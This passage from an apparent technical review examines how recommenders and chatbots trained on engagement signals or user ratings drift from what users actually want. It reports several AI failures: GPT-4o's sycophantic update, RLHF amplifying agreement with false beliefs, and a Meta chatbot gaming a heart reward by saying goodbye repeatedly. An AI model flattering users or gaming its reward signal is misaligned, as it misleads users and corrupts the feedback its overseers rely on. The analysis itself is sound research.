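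The algorithm did much better on engagement. Milli and colleagues cite Twitter's own randomised experiments, which found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the platform. Engagement was therefore a weak guide to what users said they wanted, and among political tweets it favoured those they said they wanted less. The algorithm's political tweets also expressed 0.75 standard deviations more anger.

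Milli and colleagues then re-ranked each participant's twenty or so tweets by the participant's stated preferences. The new selection was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's, but it was less partisan almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the participant's political opponents. Following stated preferences may therefore have its own drawbacks.

The same people rated both selections without knowing which one each tweet came from, which is a strength of the design. But the sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users overall, and the study captured a single point in time.

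The study by Milli and colleagues also does not test a bandit learner's intervals. They had no access to Twitter's predictions, which may have been accurate about engagement. Stated preferences are also an imperfect measure of satisfaction. *Recommendation and Temptation* (Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck, 2025) models explicit ratings as a mixture of an item's value and its appeal, and assumes only that ratings give more weight to value than choices do.

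### Replies as a sign of approval

A newer study, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), suggests one reason for the gap. The researchers collected the feeds of 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) in autumn 2024. They asked each user about 19 personal values, such as caring and tradition, and used a language model to identify the values expressed in posts.

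Posts from the accounts people followed reflected their values moderately well, with an average rank correlation of 0.30. Among these posts, however, the algorithm tended to promote values that users held less strongly (−0.15). A replication again found a negative correlation for Democrats (−0.20) but a slightly positive one for Republicans (0.04).

Likes and reposts correlated with users' own values, with coefficients between 0.22 and 0.41. Replies showed almost no correlation (0.06 for Republicans and −0.07 for Democrats). According to Epstein and colleagues, X may give a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. People often reply to posts because they disagree with them, so a learner that treats replies as approval would show them more posts they dislike and get more replies.

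This explanation is plausible but untested. The personal engagement data contain only 961 events. Replies make up 6.8% of engagement, which would be about 65 replies. Epstein and colleagues say that a causal test is still needed.

### Chatbot ratings as bandit feedback

Training a chatbot is a contextual bandit problem when each interaction consists of one prompt, one response and a rating. The prompt is the context, the possible responses are the arms and the rating is the reward. There are too many possible responses to try each one, so developers usually train a reward model to predict people's ratings or preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they then train the chatbot to write responses that the reward model scores highly. Longer conversations do not fit the bandit framework as well, because each response affects what the user writes next.

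In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days after completing the release. The new version was sycophantic, flattering users, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and encouraging impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

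Before OpenAI released the update, automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and had no specific test for sycophancy. The user trial was a poor safeguard because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same signal that had helped cause the sycophancy.

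OpenAI had little reason to exaggerate its own mistake, so its account is good evidence that a large developer misread user ratings. The account is weaker evidence about how much the ratings contributed, because the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI published no comparison with a version trained without the ratings.

### How a slight preference for agreement grows

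*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows how training can turn a slight preference among raters into a strong tendency in a chatbot.

Suppose that before RLHF a chatbot agrees with users' stated false beliefs 30% of the time, and that raters prefer an agreeing response to a correcting one 62% of the time. A standard reward model gives the agreeing response a score that is higher by the log-odds of this preference, ln(0.62/0.38), or about 0.5.

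In an idealised version of RLHF, training multiplies the probability of each response by exp(β × score), then rescales the results to add up to 1. β measures how strongly training favours high scores. If all agreeing responses have the same score and all correcting responses score 0.5 less, training multiplies the odds of agreement by exp(0.5β).

| Training strength β | Responses that agree with the false belief |
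|---|---|
| 0 | 30% |
| 2 | 54% |
| 4 | 76% |
| 10 | 98% |

In this example, the reward model predicts the raters' preferences perfectly, and the raters can read the whole response, unlike evaluators who see only part of what a system did. The chatbot becomes sycophantic because training uses the raters' preferences as the objective and optimizes for them much more consistently than the raters do.

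When scores vary within each group, Shapira and colleagues prove that training increases agreement exactly when agreeing responses have a higher average value of exp(β × score). For weak training (small β), this amounts to comparing average scores, but as β grows, the best responses in each group matter more. Suppose every agreeing response scores 1, while 95% of corrections score 0 and 5% score 3. Agreement increases at β = 1 but decreases at β = 2, because the few corrections that score 3 then count for more.

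One study tested whether three public reward models favoured responses that agreed with the user over responses that corrected them. It used factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the chatbot's answer, and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses for each prompt. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on 30–40% of prompts.

Shapira and colleagues then had a chatbot write several responses to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more responses made the result more sycophantic on prompts where the reward model favoured agreement, and less sycophantic on the others. A chatbot was also more sycophantic after RLHF than before it.

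These measurements have two main weaknesses. Shapira and colleagues used different instructions to produce the two groups of responses, so the reward models' scores may partly reflect differences in tone. The reward models were also small and public, whereas deployed chatbots often use larger, private ones.

Thumbs-up ratings may be especially prone to this problem because they come from the person who wrote the prompt. A user with a false belief may rate a response highly because it agrees with them and they think it is correct, while an independent rater might not share the belief. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that ratings from prompt writers therefore produce more sycophancy, but they have not tested this.

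Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest penalty on agreement that would stop training from increasing it. In the example with a preference of 62%, the penalty is 0.5, which cancels the difference in scores. Applying the penalty requires a reliable way to detect agreement with false beliefs, and they did not test the penalty on a chatbot.

### Meta's test of heart reactions

Meta has published a randomised test of a similar signal. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether a Meta AI user would give a response a "Love" reaction, shown as a heart. They then trained two versions of a chatbot with this reward alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety, giving it a moderate weight in one version and a large weight in the other. They randomly assigned users to one of these versions or to a baseline without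 the new reward, with at least a million prompts for each.

| | Baseline | Moderate weight | Large weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million responses | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The chatbots learned to say goodbye because users often give hearts at the end of a conversation. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to get a heart. The version with the large weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly while the user was still writing to it. Both new versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

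The experiment gives good evidence that training on hearts produced more hearts, though the confidence intervals are probably too narrow. Han and colleagues assigned users to versions but treated every prompt as independent, and one user's reactions are likely to be correlated. If this correlation raised the variance by about 17%, the gain for the moderate weight would no longer be statistically significant, while the gain for the large weight would remain significant even with an eightfold increase.

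It is unclear whether users were more satisfied. Han and colleagues say they do not claim to optimise true satisfaction. The helpfulness score fell, but it comes from another reward model, trained on paid annotators' judgements, so it does not directly measure what users thought either.

Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because new users who gave hearts more often were more likely to be active in their second week. This is a correlation across users, and the same kind of correlation was also positive for Thumbtack's misleading signal. Han and colleagues do not report whether a version that receives more hearts also retains more users, which is the relevant question.

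Their reward model did predict hearts well. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, none trained directly on hearts, its average score correlated at 0.95 with the rate of hearts in live tests. Like an accurate prediction of clicks, this shows only that the model predicts the proxy, though a developer could take it as proof that the reward model works.

### High ratings for risky conversations

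In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, a chatbot made by Anthropic, where several of them work. They looked for conversations that could leave users with false beliefs, or in which users handed moral judgements or important personal decisions to the chatbot. The most common kind of severe case, involving false beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations.

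In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk of this kind received a thumbs-up more often than average. Some users who had sent messages drafted by the chatbot later regretted it and felt that the words were not their own. A rating given during such a conversation would not reflect this regret.

The comparison does not establish that risky responses cause higher ratings. The risk was concentrated in subjects such as relationships and health, and people may rate those conversations differently whatever the chatbot writes. Sharma and colleagues had no ratings of other responses to the same users. But they tested a reward model on artificial prompts and found that it sometimes scored the riskier response higher, although its developers had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses.

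### Whether anyone measured both estimates and satisfaction

The studies differ in who ran them, what they randomised and how they checked the proxy.

| Study | Run by | Randomised | Proxy | Check on the proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Company | Message versions | Same-day signal | Conversion within 30 days |
| Milli and colleagues | Academics | Order of tweets | Engagement ranking | Stated preference for each tweet |
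| Epstein and colleagues | Academics | Nothing | Engagement ranking | Stated personal values |
| OpenAI | Company | Users in a small trial | Thumbs ratings, among others | Informal judgement of experts |
| Shapira and colleagues | Academics | Nothing involving users | Reward model scores | Factual accuracy |
| Han and colleagues | Company | Chatbot versions | Hearts | Another reward model |
| Sharma and colleagues | Company and academics | Nothing | Thumbs-up ratings | Automated rating of risk |

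The companies had the best access to data and could run experiments on real users, but outsiders cannot check their results. The academics could ask users what they wanted but could not see the platforms' predictions. None of these studies reports all three of a deployed learner's estimate of satisfaction, the interval around that estimate, and the same users' actual satisfaction.

A small survey could test the learner's estimates directly. In the example with the teasing headline, the learner estimates article A's satisfaction at 0.30, and the true value is 0.06. If the site showed A to 100 randomly chosen visitors and asked each afterwards whether they had clicked and were glad they did, about six would say yes. The 95% confidence interval would be roughly 0.02 to 0.13, which excludes the learner's estimate. The main difficulty would be getting honest answers from nearly all 100, since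 the visitors who ignore a survey may be the ones who left annoyed.

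## Learners that estimate how feedback relates to satisfaction

A learner needs an assumption or outside evidence to infer satisfaction from clicks. Several methods supply one or the other, and each fails differently when its assumption is false.

### Telling "not seen" from "not wanted"

A user who doesn't click on an item may have rejected it or may never have noticed it. Qi, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Bandit Learning with Implicit Feedback*, assume that a user clicks exactly when she looks at an item and finds it relevant, so

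click rate = chance of looking × chance that the item is relevant.

Each factor is a logistic function of its own features. The designer decides in advance which features affect whether the user looks at an item, such as its position, and which affect its relevance, such as its topic.

Separating the chance that a user looks at an item from the chance that the item is relevant lets the learner compare items that appeared in different places. Suppose students watching a lecture video are twice as likely to notice a question banner near the start as near the end. One question gets clicks on 8% of displays near the start, and another gets clicks on 6% near the end. The second question is more relevant, because it would get 12% near the start. The learner can discover the factor of two by showing the same question in both places. The absolute probabilities are harder to find, since a 40% chance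 of looking and a 30% chance of relevance give the same 12% as 60% and 20%. The learner can distinguish these cases only through the assumed shape of the curves, but the questions rank the same either way.

The algorithm uses a form of Thompson sampling to rank items by the product of the two chances. A click raises both estimates. If the user doesn't click, the algorithm estimates the probability that they looked at the item, and lowers its estimate of the item's relevance in proportion. If 30% of students look at a banner and half of those would click, the probability that a student who didn't click had looked is 0.15/0.85, or about 18%, so a missing click is weak evidence against the question.

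Qi and colleagues prove that regret grows like √T log T if the learner's beliefs are exact, although their algorithm only approximates those beliefs. They also show that regret can grow linearly if a learner treats every missing click as a rejection. They tested the method on four months of logs from XuetangX, a Chinese online course platform that showed banners with quiz questions for a few seconds during videos. The method's estimated click rate was 40.6% higher than that of random placement and 8.9% higher than that of standard bandit learners.

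If the designer puts a feature in the wrong list, the learner misestimates its effect. For example, a large picture may only make an item easier to notice, but a learner that treats picture size as part of relevance will overrate items with large pictures. The method also doesn't model what happens after the click, and all its tests measured click rates. It treats a teasing headline as part of relevance, so it would still rank article A above article B.

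### Inferring a hidden reward from several signals

In interaction-grounded learning, satisfaction is a reward that the learner never observes. The learner sees who the user is, chooses an item and observes a response, such as a click, a like or a dislike. It tries to infer which responses indicate satisfaction.

In the first version, by Xie and colleagues in 2021, the response depends only on the reward, so everyone responds in the same way to everything they enjoy. A second version lets responses differ between items but not between users. In their personalised version, Maghakian and colleagues let each user show satisfaction in her own way, but assume that she does so in the same way for every item. They also assume that a user would be indifferent to most items chosen at random, and that each of her signals has only one meaning.

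The learner trains a model to guess from a user's response which item she saw. Suppose a site shows a user one of ten articles at random. She enjoys only one of them, and she comments on that one and no others. A comment raises the probability that she saw that article from 10% to 100%. If she doesn't comment, the probability for each of the other nine rises only to 11%. The learner treats a response as meaningful if it more than doubles the probability of the item shown, so it can discover without being told that this user's comments are meaningful.

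A meaningful response could also be a complaint. Maghakian and colleagues found that a version with only two states, satisfied or not, sometimes favored actions that drew obviously negative responses, so they added a third state and a signal known to be negative, such as a dislike. Other meaningful responses count as +1, and the negative signal counts as −1/α, where α is the share of bad experiences that produce it. If α is 25%, a bad experience counts as −4 a quarter of the time and +1 otherwise. The average is −0.25, which has the right sign but is only a quarter of the intended −1.

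In one simulation, 100 artificial users responded with 100 words, and half of the users gave every word the opposite meaning from the other half. The learner sorted users and words into the right groups. A second simulation used Facebook posts from five news outlets, with responses drawn from a model of each outlet's readers. Maximising comments increased dissatisfaction among three of the five groups, while the three-state learner consistently chose posts that readers enjoyed. The simulation estimated enjoyment from reactions to the posts and did not measure real satisfaction.

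Maghakian and colleagues also tested the learner on data from an image recommender with hundreds of millions of users.

| | Clicks | Likes | Dislikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised learner with three states | +1.0% | +2.6% | −8.2% |
| Learner that maximises clicks | −2.1% | −4.1% | +31.1% |

The paper describes the baseline for these changes as a click-maximising learner, but if it were, the second row would be all zeros. The baseline was presumably the production system, which used a hand-tuned mix of signals. On data from another period, the three-state learner did about as well as that system, while the two-state learner got 34% more dislikes. This is encouraging because the three-state learner avoided dislikes without a hand-tuned reward, but nobody asked the users whether they were satisfied.

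Clickbait violates the method's main assumption, because the headline changes the response without changing the reward. Suppose a user is indifferent to all ten articles. She clicks on nine of them 2% of the time, and on the tenth, which has a teasing headline, 30% of the time. After a click, the probability that she saw the tenth article is 0.30/0.48, or about 63%, up from 10% before the click. The learner therefore counts the article as having satisfied her. Maghakian and colleagues acknowledge that responses can depend on content in practice. They say the problem is intractable if responses can depend arbitrarily on users and content, but hope that a more limited dependence can be handled.

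### A guarantee and its conditions

*Provably Efficient Interactive-Grounded Learning with Personalized Reward* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2024) proves the first regret bound for the personalised version. The bound is of order T^(2/3), where T is the number of rounds. For a million rounds this is 10,000, ignoring constants and factors that depend on the number of items and the complexity of the models.

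They assume that each reward is 0 or 1 and that the learner's class of models contains the truth. If S is the sum of a user's expected rewards over all K items, S must be below K/2, and the best item's expected reward must be above S/(K − S). Articles A and B satisfy both inequalities. Their satisfaction rates sum to 0.18, which is below K/2 = 1, and B's rate of 0.12 is above the threshold of 0.18/1.82, or about 0.10. The articles fail the other conditions because readers click on both whether or not they will be glad they did, and because A's headline affects how often they click.

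Zhang and colleagues also fix a weakness in the earlier estimator, whose inferred reward jumps from 0 to 1 at a cut-off. In the example with one enjoyable article out of ten, their version of the cut-off is a probability of 1. After a comment, a trained model might give that article a probability of 0.99, and a jump at 1 would then make the inferred reward 0 instead of 1. They replace the jump with a straight-line increase, from a reward of 0 at a probability of 5/9 to a reward of 1 at a probability of 1, so the article's inferred reward is 0.98.

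In one test, the learner had to recognise handwritten digits. After each guess, it received a picture of the next digit if it was right and of the previous digit if it was wrong. It reached about 90% accuracy after 60,000 rounds without seeing any labels, which is impressive, but the test is not good evidence that the slope helps. Accuracy over four runs averaged 90.3% with the slope and 89.4% with the jump, with a standard deviation of about four percentage points.

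Another test used written reactions to chatbot answers. For each of 20,000 questions, a large language model wrote one answer and a much smaller one wrote four. The large model also played the user, with instructions to be satisfied with its own answer and dissatisfied with the others. The learner improved its choices from these reactions alone. But the set-up guaranteed that reactions depended on satisfaction, which is the assumption that most needs testing with real people.

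### Combining choices with ratings

A site that also has ratings can use the difference between what people choose and what they later praise. In the model of Anwar and colleagues, an item has a value u and an appeal v for each user. The user picks the item with the highest choice score and rates it according to a feedback score:

choice score = λ_C u + (1 − λ_C) v

feedback score = λ_F u + (1 − λ_F) v.

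They assume that ratings put more weight on value than choices do (λ_F > λ_C), because people think more carefully when they rate something than when they pick it. If the weights were equal, ratings would repeat the information in the choices, and the learner could not separate value from appeal. If they differ, the two equations give

u = [(1 − λ_C) × feedback score − (1 − λ_F) × choice score] / (λ_F − λ_C).

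Suppose value has a weight of 0.25 in choices and 0.75 in ratings, and appeal has the remaining weight in each. A documentary with a value of 8 and an appeal of 2 has a choice score of 3.5 and a feedback score of 6.5, and the formula recovers the 8. An error of 0.1 in the feedback score becomes an error of 0.15 in the value. If the weight on value in ratings is only 0.30, the same feedback error becomes an error of 1.5 in the value, so the method needs that weight to differ clearly between ratings and choices.

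Knowing which weight is larger is not enough to rank items. If ratings reflected only value and choices only appeal, the documentary's scores would imply a value of 6.5 instead of 8. An item that scores 7 on both has a value of 7 under any weights, so which of the two ranks higher depends on the weights. Anwar and colleagues estimate the weights along with a short list of features for each user and item, so their estimates also depend on whether those features describe the users and items correctly.

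If the assumption is backwards, the method can fail completely. Suppose people rate a video while still excited by it, so that value has a weight of 0.25 in ratings and 0.75 in choices. A learner that assumes these two weights are swapped will report each item's appeal as its value.

Besides estimating value, the method has to account for users who ignore a valuable recommendation and do something else. Anwar and colleagues therefore have the platform recommend the item with the highest average value after allowing for what the user would do instead. For example, a user's alternative might be scrolling on another site, worth 1 to her, or studying for an exam, worth 6. They prove that choosing this item in each round is best over the whole period if the platform knows all the quantities involved.

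| Recommended item | Value | Chance that she picks it | Average value if the alternative is scrolling | Average value if the alternative is studying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentary | 8 | 10% | 1.7 | 6.2 |
| Science show | 5 | 60% | 3.4 | 5.4 |
| Clip compilation | 2 | 90% | 1.9 | 2.4 |

The science show is the best recommendation when she would otherwise scroll. When she would otherwise study, the documentary is best, mainly because she will probably decline it and study instead.

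The platform has to know the average value of users' alternatives, perhaps from surveys. Anwar and colleagues also assume that an alternative's value is unrelated to its choice score. Since value is part of that score, this holds only if more valuable alternatives are also less tempting, by just enough to offset the effect of their higher value on the score.

In a simulation with 1,000 users and 250 items, the method gave users more value than ranking by value alone, appeal alone, ratings or clicks, even when it had to estimate its inputs from past data. When the alternatives were tempting but poor, ranking by clicks did better than ranking by ratings, because it kept users on the platform.

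The method also performed best in a test based on MovieLens, a large collection of film ratings. The ratings were real, but Anwar and colleagues simulated the choices and assumed that the ratings reflected only value. They then treated the values and weights from their fitted model as the truth when comparing methods. The test therefore shows that the method works if the model is right, but provides little evidence that the model describes real viewers.

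### Return visits

If people come back because earlier visits were worthwhile, return visits could indicate satisfaction without ratings. Anwar and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Agarwal and colleagues, *System-2 Recommenders*, that uses the probability of returning as a sign of long-term satisfaction. *Learning to Suggest Breaks* (2022) includes a simple model of this idea, in which a user visits more often when the value she gets exceeds a fixed rate of decay and less often when it falls short.

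Return visits are a weak signal about any single article. Suppose 40% of visitors return the next day without a glad click, and a glad click raises that chance by 10 percentage points. Then 40.6% of those who see article A return, compared with 41.2% of those who see B. The site would have to show each article to about 105,000 randomly chosen visitors to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. A large site could do this for some articles, but not for all of them before they go out of date.

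The method also needs return visits to depend on value, not appeal. If every click builds a habit that adds another 5 points to the chance of a return visit, whether or not the user is glad she clicked, the return rates become 42.1% for A and 41.95% for B, and the site again prefers A. In the model in *Learning to Suggest Breaks*, interest declines with long use, so a user may stay away because she has had enough for now, not because the site showed her poor items.

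### When watching is not enough

In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) ask whether an observer can tell from a person's choices alone that the person misperceives results. They model the person as a Thompson sampler who repeatedly chooses an arm and sees it succeed or fail.

Suppose two arms succeed 60% and 40% of the time. The person notices 90% of successes and mistakes 30% of failures for successes, so the arms seem to succeed 66% and 54% of the time. An unbiased person whose arms really succeed at those rates would make each choice with the same probability. An observer therefore cannot tell the two people apart, however many choices they see, just as they could not use clicks to tell the clickbait world from the honest one. In simulations with up to 800 choices, several statistical methods identified the biased person 50.0% of the time, which is no better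 than guessing.

In this example the bias changes the apparent success rates but not their order, so an observer could still identify the better arm. Confirmation bias can do more damage, because it makes a person more likely to misread a failure if she expects success. In one simulated version, a person who expects an arm to succeed 90% of the time notices only 1% of its failures. Biechy and colleagues prove that such a person may stay with a worse arm forever. In one simulation, her regret after 1,000 rounds was 17 times that of an unbiased person.

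The observer can detect this bias by making an arm fail several times in a row and seeing whether the person gives up. Suppose her prior for the arm is a beta distribution with parameters 5 and 1, so she expects it to succeed 83% of the time. After 16 failures, an unbiased person's estimate falls to 5/22, or 23%, and she will probably switch. In the simulation, the biased person registered fewer than one in 3,000 of these failures at the start. She would count all 16 as successes, and her estimate would rise to 95%.

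Choices after 16 forced failures separated the two types of people almost completely, with a total variation distance (a measure from 0 to 1 of how much two distributions differ) of at least 0.9. A gentler version, which made an arm fail only when the person picked it, took 27 rounds but imposed about ten failures on an unbiased person instead of 16. These numbers are for an extreme bias, and weaker biases are harder to detect.

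The test does not work for every bias. If the person never mistakes a failure for a success but misses some successes, forced failures look the same to her as to an unbiased person, so they don't reveal her bias. Biechy and colleagues leave open which interventions would identify other fixed biases, and whether watching alone could ever identify confirmation bias. They tested the theory only in simulations and with language models, and they warn that 16 failures in a row would drive real users away. They say that fabricating outcomes should be prohibited, and recommend using real counter-evidence with people who have consented.

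For a news site, a useful intervention must change something that satisfied and disappointed readers respond to differently. For example, the site could show some visitors a version of A's headline that includes the fact it usually leaves out. If readers who would have been disappointed no longer click and the others still do, A's click rate falls from 30% to its satisfaction rate of 6%. Asking readers directly whether they were satisfied requires fewer assumptions about how they will react.

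### Asking 1% of the readers who click

Suppose the site asks a random 1% of readers who click whether they were glad they did. The share who say yes estimates q, and multiplying it by the click rate gives an estimate of satisfaction per display. The click rates are already precise, so nearly all the uncertainty comes from the survey. With m answers for each article, the variance of the estimated difference in satisfaction is

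[c_A² q_A(1 − q_A) + c_B² q_B(1 − q_B)] / m = 0.018 / m.

The true difference is 0.06. For an 80% chance that a 95% interval around the estimated difference excludes zero, it has to be about 2.8 standard errors. This requires

m = 0.018 × (2.8 / 0.06)² ≈ 40

answers for each article. If the difference were only 0.01 and the variance stayed the same, the site would need about 1,400.

With forty answers, the 95% intervals are typically 0.06 ± 0.04 for A and 0.12 ± 0.02 for B. More answers narrow these intervals, but more clicks hardly do. The intervals now express the learner's uncertainty about satisfaction, so even a pessimistic rule that compared their lower ends would pick B.

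If everyone answers, the site needs to show A about 13,000 times and B about 27,000 times. If only 10% of readers respond, it needs ten times as many displays. A learner that maximises clicks would not collect enough answers about B, because it shows B only about 2,200 times in a million visits. About 330 of those visitors click, and the site would ask three of them. The site therefore has to show B more often than this learner would, at least until it has enough answers.

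A low response rate only slows the survey down as long as glad and disappointed readers are equally likely to respond. If glad readers are k times as likely to respond, the share of yes answers is

kq / (kq + 1 − q).

| How much more likely glad readers are to respond | Estimated satisfaction from A | Estimated satisfaction from B | Article that looks better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally likely | 0.060 | 0.120 | B |
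| 3 times | 0.129 | 0.138 | B |
| 3.5 times | 0.140 | 0.140 | Neither |
| 5 times | 0.167 | 0.143 | A |

When glad readers are three times as likely to respond as disappointed ones, the ranking is still right, but the site needs about 1,900 answers per article instead of 40 to establish it. When they are more than 3.5 times as likely to respond, the ranking is wrong, and more answers make the site more confident in it. If glad readers are more likely to respond only for article A, perhaps because its disappointed readers leave before the question appears, a factor of 2.7 is enough to reverse the ranking. If disappointed readers were more likely to respond, B would stay ahead.

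A high response rate limits how much missing answers can distort the comparison. If 20% of the answers for A and 80% of those for B are yes, and at least 84% of those asked respond, B stays ahead whatever the others would have said. If fewer respond, the site could follow up with a random sample of the readers who didn't answer, perhaps offering a small payment, and use their answers to correct the estimate.

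The survey also relies on readers being able to judge an article soon after reading it. It misses later regret and excludes people who would have enjoyed an article but never clicked.

### Vendors who choose their own click rates

Once a site measures what happens after a click, it can also discourage vendors from exaggerating. Kleine Buening and colleagues consider a platform with the utility

sμ − λ(s − μ)²,

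where s is an item's click rate, μ is its average value after a click, and λ is the weight on the gap between them. The platform's preferred click rate is (1 + 1/(2λ))μ. With λ = 5, this gives the rate of 0.88 in the earlier example, where the best item is worth 0.8.

A penalty in the platform's own accounts does not affect vendors, so the algorithm UCB-S removes items whose click rates differ from the preferred level. It applies a UCB rule to the values of the remaining items, or picks an item at random if none remain.

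If the vendor of the item worth 0.8 exaggerates until everyone clicks, the platform could detect this after about 570 displays, using the Hoeffding intervals from the two-article example. The vendor would then have about 570 clicks, compared with up to 880,000 in a million visits at the preferred rate, so the vendor does better by being honest. The actual algorithm has to allow for many items and long runs, so detection may take longer.

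Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that regret is of order √(KT), up to logarithmic factors, in every Nash equilibrium, where no vendor can gain by changing only its own click rate. Simulations in which vendors gradually adjusted their descriptions supported the theory. The guarantee of honesty is strong only for items nearly as good as the best. If an item is worth 0.3 less than the best one, its click rate may be off by an amount on the order of 0.3.

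The method assumes that the platform observes an unbiased measure of value after every click. If the platform surveyed 1% of clickers, collecting 570 answers would take 57,000 clicks even if everyone responded. If it used viewing time instead, vendors could profit by making videos that are hard to stop watching but leave viewers no better off.

### Better estimates and the wrong objective

A learner that separates value from appeal usually has to estimate both, and a company could use the estimates of appeal to exploit its users. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, argue that it is more dangerous for an AI system to know people's irrationalities than their values. To achieve its goals, a system that knows only people's values has to offer them something they value, while one that knows only their irrationalities has to exploit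 those. They conclude that a system should learn values directly instead of learning irrationalities and deducing values from behaviour.

They illustrate the argument with a recommender that chooses one of 1,000 videos each day. Each video and each user has five features related to preferences and five related to irrationalities, such as a weakness for cliffhangers. The user watches to the end with probability exp(−D − E), where D is the squared distance between video and user for preferences and E is the squared distance for irrationalities. Watching is worth 10 − 100D to the user, and doing something else is worth 0.

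| System | Videos watched to the end | Average benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Knows everything, maximises viewing | 77% | −2.4 |
| Chooses the video the user would prefer | 46% | +3 |

A rough calculation explains the negative result. A viewing rate of 77% means that D + E is about 0.26. Both distances affect viewing equally, so a system that maximises viewing will leave each at about 0.13 on average. A video is worthwhile only if D is below 0.1, so at 0.13 the user loses about 3 per video watched, or 2.4 per recommendation.

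A system that started out knowing only users' preferences did less harm at first than one that knew only their irrationalities, although users watched as many videos with either one. As each system learned the rest from users' behaviour, the first became more harmful and the second less harmful, and both approached a loss of about 2.4.

Whether users lose overall depends on the value of their other activities. If watching were worth 20 − 100D, the system that maximises viewing would benefit them, though less than the system with the second objective. The model therefore gives stronger support to the claim that users do better under the second objective than to the claim that maximising viewing leaves them worse off than not watching.

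The results also suggest a reply to the objection. Complete knowledge of the user is harmful in this model because the system uses it to maximise viewing. A system with the same knowledge could choose the videos that users prefer, so changing the objective is a separate safeguard from limiting what the system learns. The method of Anwar and colleagues can also serve either objective. In the example with three videos, its estimates lead to the science show if the platform maximises value and the user would otherwise scroll. If the platform maximises viewing, the same estimates lead to the clip compilation, which she picks 90% of the time.

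This safeguard lasts only as long as the company keeps its objective. In the model, choosing what users prefer cuts the share of videos watched to the end from 77% to 46%, so a company that earns money from viewing has a reason to change the objective later. It would still have the estimates of its users' weaknesses. The reader survey carries less of this risk because it measures how many readers were glad they clicked on each article, without modeling what tempts any particular reader.
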